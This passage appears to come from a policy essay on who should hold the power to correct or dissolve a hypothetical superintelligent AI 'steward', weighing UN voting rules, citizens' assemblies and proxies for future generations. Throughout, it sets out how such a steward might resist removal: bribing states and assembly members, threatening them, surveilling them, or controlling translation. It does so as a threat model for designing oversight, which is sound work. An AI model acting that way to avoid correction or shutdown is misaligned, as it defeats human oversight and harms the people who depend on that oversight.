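If all 193 members of the United Nations voted, hardly anyone's power would be exactly zero, and the United States would need allies to block a two-thirds vote based on IMF quotas. But weighting votes by population would still leave small countries with almost no influence, and weighting them by economic size would do the same to poor countries. Only equal votes and the double majority give Ethiopia and Iceland a substantial say. A double majority can do this even if the second count is based on wealth. If dissolution needed the support of four countries with two-thirds of the IMF quotas,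 India, Ethiopia and Iceland would each have 11 percent of the power instead of none.

### Nine percent of humanity

Equal votes have the opposite problem. A two-thirds majority of the UN's members is 129 countries. By the UN's population estimates for 2025, the 129 smallest have about 720 million people, just under 9 percent of humanity. They could dissolve a steward that the other 91 percent wanted to keep. Sixty-five countries could block dissolution, and the 65 smallest have fewer than 80 million people, about 1 percent of humanity.

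Such a split is unlikely, since small countries do not vote as a bloc against large ones, but someone could create one by buying votes. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59 percent on average while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A steward trying to stay in office could offer far more, such as free electricity or a new port, and in the smallest countries this would cost very little.

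Weighting votes by population alone would not be much better. The 18 most populous countries have about two-thirds of the world's population, so they could dissolve the steward against the wishes of the other 175.

Requiring both two-thirds of countries and two-thirds of humanity prevents either group from acting alone, but also gives opponents two ways to block. The EU's four-state rule suggests a remedy for each. A group blocking by population could be required to include at least ten countries, so India and China could not block by themselves. A group blocking by number of countries could be required to represent at least 5 percent of humanity. The smallest countries could then block only if about 110 of them joined together or some larger ones joined them, and that many governments would be much harder for the steward to buy.

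Of the candidates so far, a supermajority of this kind would be the most legitimate holder of the power to dissolve a steward. It would also be among the slowest to act, so the guardians should keep the power to order the first pause, and dissolution should still need the consent of most of the 60 managed countries, as in the earlier three-tier scheme.

### Why would powerful states agree?

One objection to equal votes is that powerful states will never accept them, and Intelsat's history supports this. The United States committed itself to a global satellite system in an August 1962 law. Within a month, it had chosen to negotiate outside the United Nations, partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. Bostrom similarly doubts that those who now hold power would accept a project run by the UN.

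But powerful states have accepted equal votes as one of two conditions for a decision. An amendment to the IMF's founding agreement needs the consent of three-fifths of its members, and for that condition Tuvalu counts as much as the United States. The United States can accept this because equal votes let the other members block an amendment but not impose one on it.

A powerful country also benefits when other countries can block decisions. If China feared that the United States and a few rich allies would correct the steward in their own favor, it would want a rule that let a large number of poorer countries stop them. The United States would have the same reason to want protection from China.

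A double majority based on population would give the United States, with 4 percent of the world's people, much less voting power than it has at the IMF. It might demand a third condition, such as the support of countries holding two-thirds of IMF quotas. The United States could then block a decision with Japan, Germany and Britain, since the four hold 33.7 percent of the quotas. This concession would be reasonable for votes to correct a steward, where a wrongful change is the greater danger. It would be risky for votes to dissolve one, because a failing steward could stay in office by winning over only four governments.

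## Citizens chosen by lot: global assemblies

*Sortition* means choosing decision-makers by lottery from the population. Courts already choose juries this way, and a jury's verdict can send someone to prison. One attraction of sortition is that a steward could not spend years studying decision-makers who were picked only a month earlier, as it could with the leaders of four governments it needed to win over.

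A *citizens' assembly* applies the same idea to public policy. Organizers invite people at random, then pick members from those who accept, using quotas for age, sex, education and other traits. Without quotas, most members would be people who already like politics. Members hear from experts, discuss the issue in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations. Organizers usually pay members so that poorer people can afford to take part.

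The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that such assemblies could do much of the work of elected parliaments. Elections favor people who are ambitious, well connected and good at raising money, and the winners owe something to their parties and donors. A member chosen by lot doesn't have to raise campaign money or seek reelection. Lobbyists cannot cultivate future members, because nobody knows who will be chosen, but they could still try to influence the organizers, who choose the question and the experts. Landemore also thinks a varied group solves problems better than a group of similar experts, because its members make different mistakes.

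### The first global assembly

In 2021 a network of civil society groups held the first global citizens' assembly, on the climate and ecological crisis. Global Assembly (2022), the organizers' report, describes how they chose the members. An algorithm picked 100 points on a map, with densely populated areas more likely to be picked. A local organization near each point then looked for candidates. From the pool of 675, a second lottery chose one person for each point so that the group resembled humanity in age, gender, education and opinions about climate change. China and India got 18 places each, and the United States got five.

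Ninety-nine people began and 98 finished. They met online for 68 hours over 12 weeks, mostly in groups of about five, and approved each clause of a declaration by majority vote. In the declaration, they asked governments, among other things, to enforce the Paris climate agreement and to add a right to a healthy environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Some members presented an early version by video at COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow.

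The project raised $972,535 of its $1.2 million target, mostly from charitable foundations. Scotland's citizens' assembly cost £0.938 million, according to the Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*, so a global assembly need not cost much more than a national one.

*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the assembly. Curato had chaired one of its advisory committees, but the evaluation openly describes what went wrong. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between members and the local hosts who recruited them, but some hosts recruited friends or relatives of acquaintances. Many hosts could not knock on doors during the pandemic, and one in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street.

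Ireland's national citizens' assembly had a similar problem in 2018, when it dropped seven replacement members because a recruiter had found them through personal contacts. Someone could rig a vote on a steward by supplying the candidates, without tampering with the lottery.

Curato and colleagues also found that members from very different backgrounds expressed a fairly narrow range of views. They rarely discussed how to adapt to a hotter climate, and nobody critiqued capitalism in depth. The evaluators suspect that the assembly's nine expert advisers contributed to this by choosing to concentrate on what people could do in the next five years. Many members compared the experience to a classroom, and one enthusiastically told an interviewer about praise from the "teacher", meaning the facilitator. Experts mostly spoke in recorded videos, and members had only one chance to question any of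 them in front of the whole assembly. An assembly judging a steward would need more chances than that, because its members would have to cross-examine witnesses.

Two of the assembly's organizers, Mellier and Wilson, concede in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023) that it had little effect on climate policy. No institution had given it a mandate, and its question was so broad that its recommendations were too general for negotiators to use. Members became more pessimistic after watching the summit.

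### A second attempt in 2026

The next global assembly had more official support. In November 2025 Brazil, the host of that year's climate summit, launched a "Citizens' Track" to give ordinary people "a direct, formal role" in climate policy, according to PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025).

The assembly's 105 members met online for 42 hours between 17 January and 14 March 2026 to discuss food and climate. The plan had been to convene 300, as Democracy Without Borders reported. Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* describes a lottery that draws members from at least 60 countries, with a maximum for each country and slightly more places for those most vulnerable to climate change. The 2021 lottery had missed every Pacific island.

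They agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85 percent support, including that at least three-quarters of farm subsidies should reward sustainable practices. Rich Wilson, an organizer of both assemblies, writes in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026) that support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial livestock farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions. "Nobody engineered that," he adds. He may be right, but one assembly isn't enough to establish it, because a second one with different experts might have reached a different conclusion.

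The organizers took the results to policymakers and journalists in London in June, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. In November the next climate summit, in Antalya, ended without its main agreement. *After Antalya* (Rekers and Rekers, 2026) explains that close to 200 governments have to agree at these summits, and that outside organizations can attend only as observers without a vote. The assembly's 105 members, however united, had no power to make a government act.

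### Asking the public about AI

Technology companies have put questions about AI to larger groups through *deliberative polling*. Participants answer a survey, discuss the issue with the help of briefing materials and experts, and then answer the survey again. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) covers a forum in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed the principles that should guide chatbots. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes a later forum of 503 people from India and the United States, which Microsoft and four other companies helped organize.

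Repeating the survey shows that discussion can change people's opinions a lot. In 2019 the Stanford lab gathered 523 American voters for a weekend. The share of Republicans among them who wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave the country fell from 79 to 40 percent, while opinions in a control group changed much less.

The four countries in the chatbot forum have about 8 percent of the world's people, so a sample of 1,545 from them could not represent humanity. The companies were also free to ignore the answers. The guiding questions in 2025 were how people should use AI agents and where users saw the most value in them, which left little room for participants who thought nobody should build such agents.

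### Irish assemblies and Irish voters

National assemblies have had much more influence, and Ireland's are the best known. In 2013 a convention of 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended legalizing same-sex marriage. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended ending the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. Neither body could change the law, because amending the Irish constitution requires a referendum. Voters approved same-sex marriage by 62 percent in 2015 and the change on abortion by 66 percent in 2018.

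Voters did not always follow the assemblies. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, they voted 73 percent against lowering the minimum age for presidents, which the convention had also recommended. In 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of a later assembly's work, though the government had changed the wording. Politicians also decided which recommendations went to a referendum. The convention recommended lowering the voting age to 16, but no government has held a referendum on it.

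Mongolia gives randomly chosen citizens a more secure role. A 2017 law requires a deliberative poll before parliament amends the constitution. The online publication Democracy Technologies says the method contributed to constitutional changes there, but parliament still makes the decision. No global assembly has had binding power either, so giving one a key to a steward's override would have no direct precedent.

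### Who is missing from a random hundred

A lottery gives every person in the world the same chance of a seat, which fits the all-affected principle better than one vote per government does. But it doesn't guarantee a small country any seats. Sierra Leone has about 0.1 percent of the world's people, so the chance that a random draw of 100 people includes no one from there is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent.

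| Members drawn at random | Chance that Sierra Leone has none |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 300 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

Sierra Leone was lucky in 2021 and got a member. About three-quarters of the UN's members got none.

Replacing the members regularly would give more countries a turn. If a panel of 100 changed completely every year, Sierra Leone would have a member about once a decade, but the steward might need correcting in one of the other years. An assembly of 1,000 could instead reserve a seat for each of the 193 UN member states and draw the other 807 members in proportion to population. Tuvalu would then always have a seat, and India could expect more than 140. But one person from Tuvalu would not represent its government or its other residents as a delegate does.

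A small assembly can also reach the wrong result by chance. Suppose that 55 percent of humanity would want to keep the steward after hearing the evidence. A majority of 100 randomly chosen people would favor dissolving it about 13 percent of the time, compared with 0.07 percent for 1,000 people. Requiring two-thirds of the 100 to vote for dissolution would cut the risk to less than one in 100,000.

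A larger assembly would not help if all its members heard the same misleading evidence. One remedy is to hold three assemblies at once, let a different group choose the experts for each, and require two of the three to agree. Sharply different conclusions would suggest that the choice of experts had affected the results.

### Slow to gather and easy to find

The 2026 assembly took about six months from the first lottery to the last session. An assembly that had to be set up from scratch would be too slow to order an emergency pause, so that power would stay with the guardians.

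A standing panel would be quicker. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent council of 24 citizens since 2019. A lottery picks its members from people who have already served on an assembly. They stay for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months. A steward's panel could work the same way, but the steward would then have months to study the members. Bribing 51 of 100 known members with a million dollars each would cost $51 million, very little for anyone who controlled 60 countries' power grids, and threatening them might cost even less.

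Ancient Athens kept a pool of about 6,000 jurors and, by the fourth century BC, assigned them to courts by lot on the morning of the trial, so nobody knew in advance whom to bribe. An assembly overseeing the steward could likewise train 10,000 people and draw 1,000 of them only when there was a decision to make. To be confident of a majority, a briber would have to win over more than half of the whole pool.

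Organizers could also keep the members' names secret, as some American judges have done with jurors in organized crime trials since the 1970s. This would work less well against a steward that ran the telephone network and could see who had suddenly started attending long video calls. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking that the lottery had been fair. Publishing the names after the vote would partly solve that problem but expose members to revenge.

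The people who assist the members are another weak point. In 2021 each member had a local host who arranged internet access and translation, so a dishonest host could have changed what a member heard or said. Curato and colleagues recommend digital tools for real-time translation in future. An assembly judging a steward would have to make sure the steward did not supply those tools.

### Lafont's objection

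The philosopher Cristina Lafont would object to a binding key even if nobody could bribe or mislead the assembly's members. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that giving such assemblies the power to decide requires everyone else to defer to them blindly. Voters can remove a politician who ignores them, but they cannot remove assembly members, who are chosen by lot and serve only briefly.

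Defenders reply that the members resemble the public, so they will decide as the public would. Lafont answers that they resemble it only at the start, because deliberation is supposed to change their minds and the rest of the population has not gone through it. After the 29-point shift in 2026, for example, a farmer who disagreed with the result could not tell whether the same evidence would have persuaded him too. Lafont thinks assemblies should inform and challenge public debate but leave the decision to the public.

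Her argument is strong, but it also counts against giving authority to a foreign president or a laboratory's trustees. A lottery would at least give people in the managed countries a chance to take part.

Ireland met the objection by giving voters the final decision. A worldwide referendum on a steward would be slow, and many governments would not hold it honestly. The steward could also try to persuade billions of voters at once. A vote by governments is an inferior substitute, since many of them do not answer to their citizens, but the world knows how to hold one.

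The assembly's power could therefore differ between correction and dissolution. A correction could require the assembly's consent, as well as that of the guardians and the states, as a further check on insiders. Members would only have to refuse a change whose purpose nobody could explain to them, not design the change themselves. If members came from a trained pool and met every other day, the 42 hours of discussion that the 2026 assembly needed would fit into the 30 days' notice before a correction.

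The citizens' assembly could have the right to force states to vote on dissolving the steward, rather than another veto over dissolution, which would give a failing steward one more way to stay in office. If 60 percent of the assembly's members asked for dissolution, every government would have to vote within a month. Governments that the steward had corrupted could still vote to keep it, but they would have to do so in public, after a random sample of humanity had heard the evidence and asked them to dissolve it.

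## People not yet born: commissioners and experiments

A lottery among everyone alive still leaves out people born later. A three-day pause would be over before they were born, but the decision whether to dissolve the steward could shape their whole lives. They would grow up either under a steward that the living had chosen to keep or in a world that had permanently lost a good one, and nobody can ask them which they would prefer.

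In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill expect future generations to outnumber people alive today by thousands or millions to one, and give them the same moral value as people alive today.

The all-affected principle seems to entitle people not yet born to a say, but it is hard to apply to them. Dissolving the steward would change where people lived, whom they met and when they had children, so it would change who was born. Somebody born into a poorer world after dissolution could hardly complain of being worse off, because without dissolution that person would never have existed. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. He did not conclude that the living may ignore later people, because it still matters how good their lives are, whoever they turn out to be.

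### Commissioners in Israel, Hungary and Wales

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its only commissioner, the judge Shlomo Shoham, received every bill. He could demand documents from public bodies, though a minister could withhold them on grounds such as national security.

The commissioner's strongest power came from a scheduling rule. Committee chairmen had to give him "reasonable time" to study a bill before they debated it, according to a translation of the law by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations. He could delay a bill by asking for more time, and a long enough delay can kill a bill. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* notes that the World Future Council, an advocacy group, considered this an informal veto.

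Shoham seldom used it, and then only behind the scenes, because delays risked antagonizing all sides. The Knesset appointed nobody after his term ended in 2006 and later abolished the post. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) lists Knesset members' objections to the commission's cost and its power to interfere in their work. One member complained that an outsider was "determining morally what is good and what is bad".

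Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He investigated environmental complaints and could call on polluters to stop and go to court if they refused. In 2012 a new law merged his office into that of a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. One of the commissioner's deputies still covers future generations but has much less independence than Fülöp had.

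John and MacAskill conclude from these two cases that offices with a veto or similarly decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive an election. Two cases are weak evidence, and neither office had a formal veto. Hungary's reform also abolished the separate ombudsman for minorities, so Fülöp's powers may not have been the reason for the reform.

The Welsh office has lasted longer. Under the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015, a commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how well they plan for the long term and makes recommendations. A body can reject a recommendation if it has a good reason and publishes its response. The commissioner used the review power in Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026), but has no power to stop anything. As the title of Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* suggests, the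 commissioner could only ask for a pause.

Advice can still influence decisions. In 2019 the Welsh first minister canceled a relief road for the M4 motorway that the commissioner had opposed, though cost was also a reason. But governments can return to a subject. *Don't take Wales backwards, warns Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (Future Generations Wales, 2026) shows the present commissioner, Derek Walker, lobbying ministers before another announcement about the M4. The office may have survived because it can only lobby, which gives ministers little reason to abolish it.

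### The UN envoy

World leaders adopted a Declaration on Future Generations at a UN summit in September 2024. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) describes it as the first agreement between governments to formally recognize the interests of people not yet born. Secretary-General Guterres had proposed a special envoy to promote those interests, and the governments "took note" of his proposal without committing to it.

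Nobody has the job yet. Soon after the summit, a senior UN official said Guterres intended to make the appointment "in the coming weeks", but in June 2025 the UN's budget committee declined to fund the post. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, which tracks the proposal, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold". Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026) reports that the Security Council has not agreed on a successor. Governments will review the declaration in 2028.

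An envoy would have been an advocate with no power to block anything. *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, from the School of International Futures (SOIF), describes the job as supporting governments and taking part in negotiations. SOIF favors philanthropic funding for the post. That is reasonable for an advocate, but donors should not fund anyone who holds a key to a steward, because they could withdraw the money after a vote they disliked.

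### Five people and a shared pool

Experiments offer some evidence on how living people treat those who come after them. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues gave groups of five a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If a group took 50 units or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80 percent chance of another. The participants were recruited online and could earn up to a dollar.

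When people decided individually, 68 percent took 10 units or fewer, their fair share. Even so, of the 18 pools whose games continued to a second group, only 4 survived the first group, and none lasted to a fourth. In another 20 pools, everyone proposed an amount and each person received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived until their games ended.

Using the median vote explains much of the difference. Suppose 68 percent of people want exactly their fair share and the rest want more. All five members of a group will then be moderate only about 15 percent of the time, but at least three will be moderate 81 percent of the time, and three are enough to set the median. Voting also reassured people that others could not take more than they themselves did, and the moderate share rose to 88 percent, which makes a moderate majority almost certain.

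The pools did much worse when the vote bound only three members of each group and left the other two free to ignore it. In simulations based on the participants' choices, 1.5 percent of these pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound all five members. A vote to dissolve a steward would similarly do little for later people if one country kept a copy running.

The later groups had no representative in this game. Voting protected them only because most participants already cared about them, and a selfish majority would have voted to empty the pool.

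### A negotiator for the next group

In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested what happens when someone speaks for those who come next. They arranged Japanese university students in chains of three-person groups. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and divide the one it chose. The first group could take 3,600 yen, which cut both of the next group's options by 900 yen, or take 2,700 yen and leave those options unchanged. Later groups faced the same kind of choice with whatever remained.

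In some chains, one member of each group was told to negotiate for the groups that followed, though that person was still paid from the present group's money. These groups chose the sustainable option 60 percent of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28 percent (7 of 25) for groups without a negotiator. The negotiators seem to have persuaded others, since 54 percent of their fellow members ended up favoring the sustainable option, compared with 28 percent of people in ordinary groups.

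Groups could see what earlier groups in their chain had chosen, and there were only 12 chains, so the 60 decisions were not independent. Among the first groups in each chain, which had nobody to copy, five of the seven with a negotiator chose sustainably, compared with one of the five without. That difference is in the same direction as the one across all 60 decisions, but the sample is very small. Kamijo and his colleagues also warn that the students may have been trying to please the professors who gave the instructions.

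Of the 33 role-playing negotiators whose final opinion was clear, 10 favored the option that hurt the people they represented.

Neither experiment tested a veto. Hauser's participants had equal votes, and Kamijo's negotiators could only persuade. Everyone in both games also knew which choice was better for later groups, whereas people deciding whether to dissolve a steward would disagree about that. The participants had a few dollars at stake, and no government or superintelligence was trying to influence them. The results are a good reason to have someone speak for later people when key holders meet, but they help very little in deciding whether that person should be able to block a world institution.

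### A seat, a delay or a veto

The case for giving future people more than a voice is that the living can otherwise impose burdens on them without their consent. John and MacAskill argue that elected officials usually look only two to five years ahead. They would begin with modest remedies, such as research institutes inside government, published assessments of each law's long-term effects, and citizens' assemblies that advise on behalf of future people.

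John and MacAskill would consider going much further in the coming decades or centuries by devoting an upper house of parliament to future generations. Every law would need its consent. A lottery would choose the members, some from among experts, and their pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later. John and MacAskill call this proposal speculative.

The pensions are an ingenious substitute for reelection, but they would work badly for members overseeing a steward. If the members kept the steward in office, the people judging them thirty years later would have grown up under its influence. If they dissolved it, their judges would remember the blackouts that followed but could not know whether dissolution had prevented a disaster.

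John and MacAskill also suggest further research on giving parents extra votes to cast for their children. About 30 percent of the world's people are under 18, so this could shift a lot of influence toward countries with young populations. It would do nothing directly for people not yet born.

The simplest way to apply these ideas to a steward is to give a proxy for future people one of the 12 guardians' keys. The proxy's vote would rarely decide the outcome. If a correction needed nine votes and each of the other 11 guardians were equally likely to vote either way, the proxy's vote would settle the result about 8 percent of the time. The seat would still give the proxy access to the evidence and a chance to persuade the others, as Kamijo's negotiators did.

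A veto over dissolution would be far more powerful and dangerous. A proxy who was right 80% of the time would block 20% of the needed dissolutions that everyone else had approved. The steward would also need to win over only one official to avoid being dissolved, and it could always argue that future people needed it.

A limited delay is the best of these options. The three-tier scheme already puts 90 days between the two votes on dissolution. Proxies could use that time to examine the evidence and publish an opinion. If they needed longer, they could postpone the second vote once, by 90 days. The steward's dangerous functions would have to stay paused throughout. The rules should fix the length of the delay so that proxies do not have to bargain for time, as Shoham did, and cannot turn a delay into a veto.

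### Answering to nobody

A proxy who can only delay decisions still has power, and people not yet born can never dismiss their proxy. The Speaker of the Knesset could remove Israel's commissioner for misconduct or incapacity, with a committee's consent, so only the parliament he was supposed to restrain could hold him to account. A proxy whom nobody could remove would be more independent, but would also be another permanent key holder, like the five countries with vetoes on the Security Council.

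Proxies also have to guess what future people would want, and may mistake their own opinions for what those people would want. Fodor (2013), in *Insitutional reprezentation of future generations; successes and barriers*, studied four national offices and found that none worked with a precise definition of future generations. The definition matters because people born in the next 20 years might badly need the steward's electricity, while people born in 300 years might suffer more from society having forgotten how to live without it.

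Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old from 2050, who tells today's readers, "Because you were bold, the air is clean." This is harmless in an annual report, but a proxy could just as easily invent a child who begged the key holders to dissolve the steward or to keep it, depending on whether the proxy distrusted or admired AI.

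Nationality could bias proxies too. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* compared Japan and China in a study with 1,781 participants. People were more willing to make sacrifices when future members of their own nation would benefit, and more selfish when the other nation would benefit. A single proxy for all future people might therefore mainly protect future members of the proxy's own country.

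A panel drawn by lot from many countries would reduce this bias. Half the panel could be assigned to argue that future people would want to keep the steward, and the other half that they would want to dissolve it. This would make it harder for anyone to present a personal opinion as the view of future people, though it would not reveal what future people want.

### Why large numbers do not settle the question

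Future people could have strong interests both in keeping a steward and in dissolving it. A good steward might protect them from pandemics and wars for centuries, but a bad one might entrench itself so thoroughly that they could never remove it.

Counting people not yet born does not help us choose between these possibilities. In the earlier example, dissolution was justified when the probability of failure exceeded about 34 percent. If each mistake harms a million times as many people, both harms grow a millionfold and the threshold stays the same.

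How long each mistake lasts can change the threshold. Suppose later people could rebuild a good steward fairly soon but could not remove a bad one, and this makes the harm from leaving a failing steward in office 20 times as large. Dissolution is then justified at a probability of 2.5 percent. If wrongful dissolution is the lasting mistake instead, and its harm becomes 20 times as large, the threshold rises to 91 percent. A proxy should therefore spend less time imagining what future people would prefer and more time finding out which mistake they could undo.

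The key holders could make dissolution easier to undo by keeping a sealed copy of the steward, which later people could restart under a new mandate. But anyone who stole the copy would have a superintelligence with no council to restrain it. Keeping only the research records would be safer, though later people would need more time to rebuild the steward, and a thief could use the records too.
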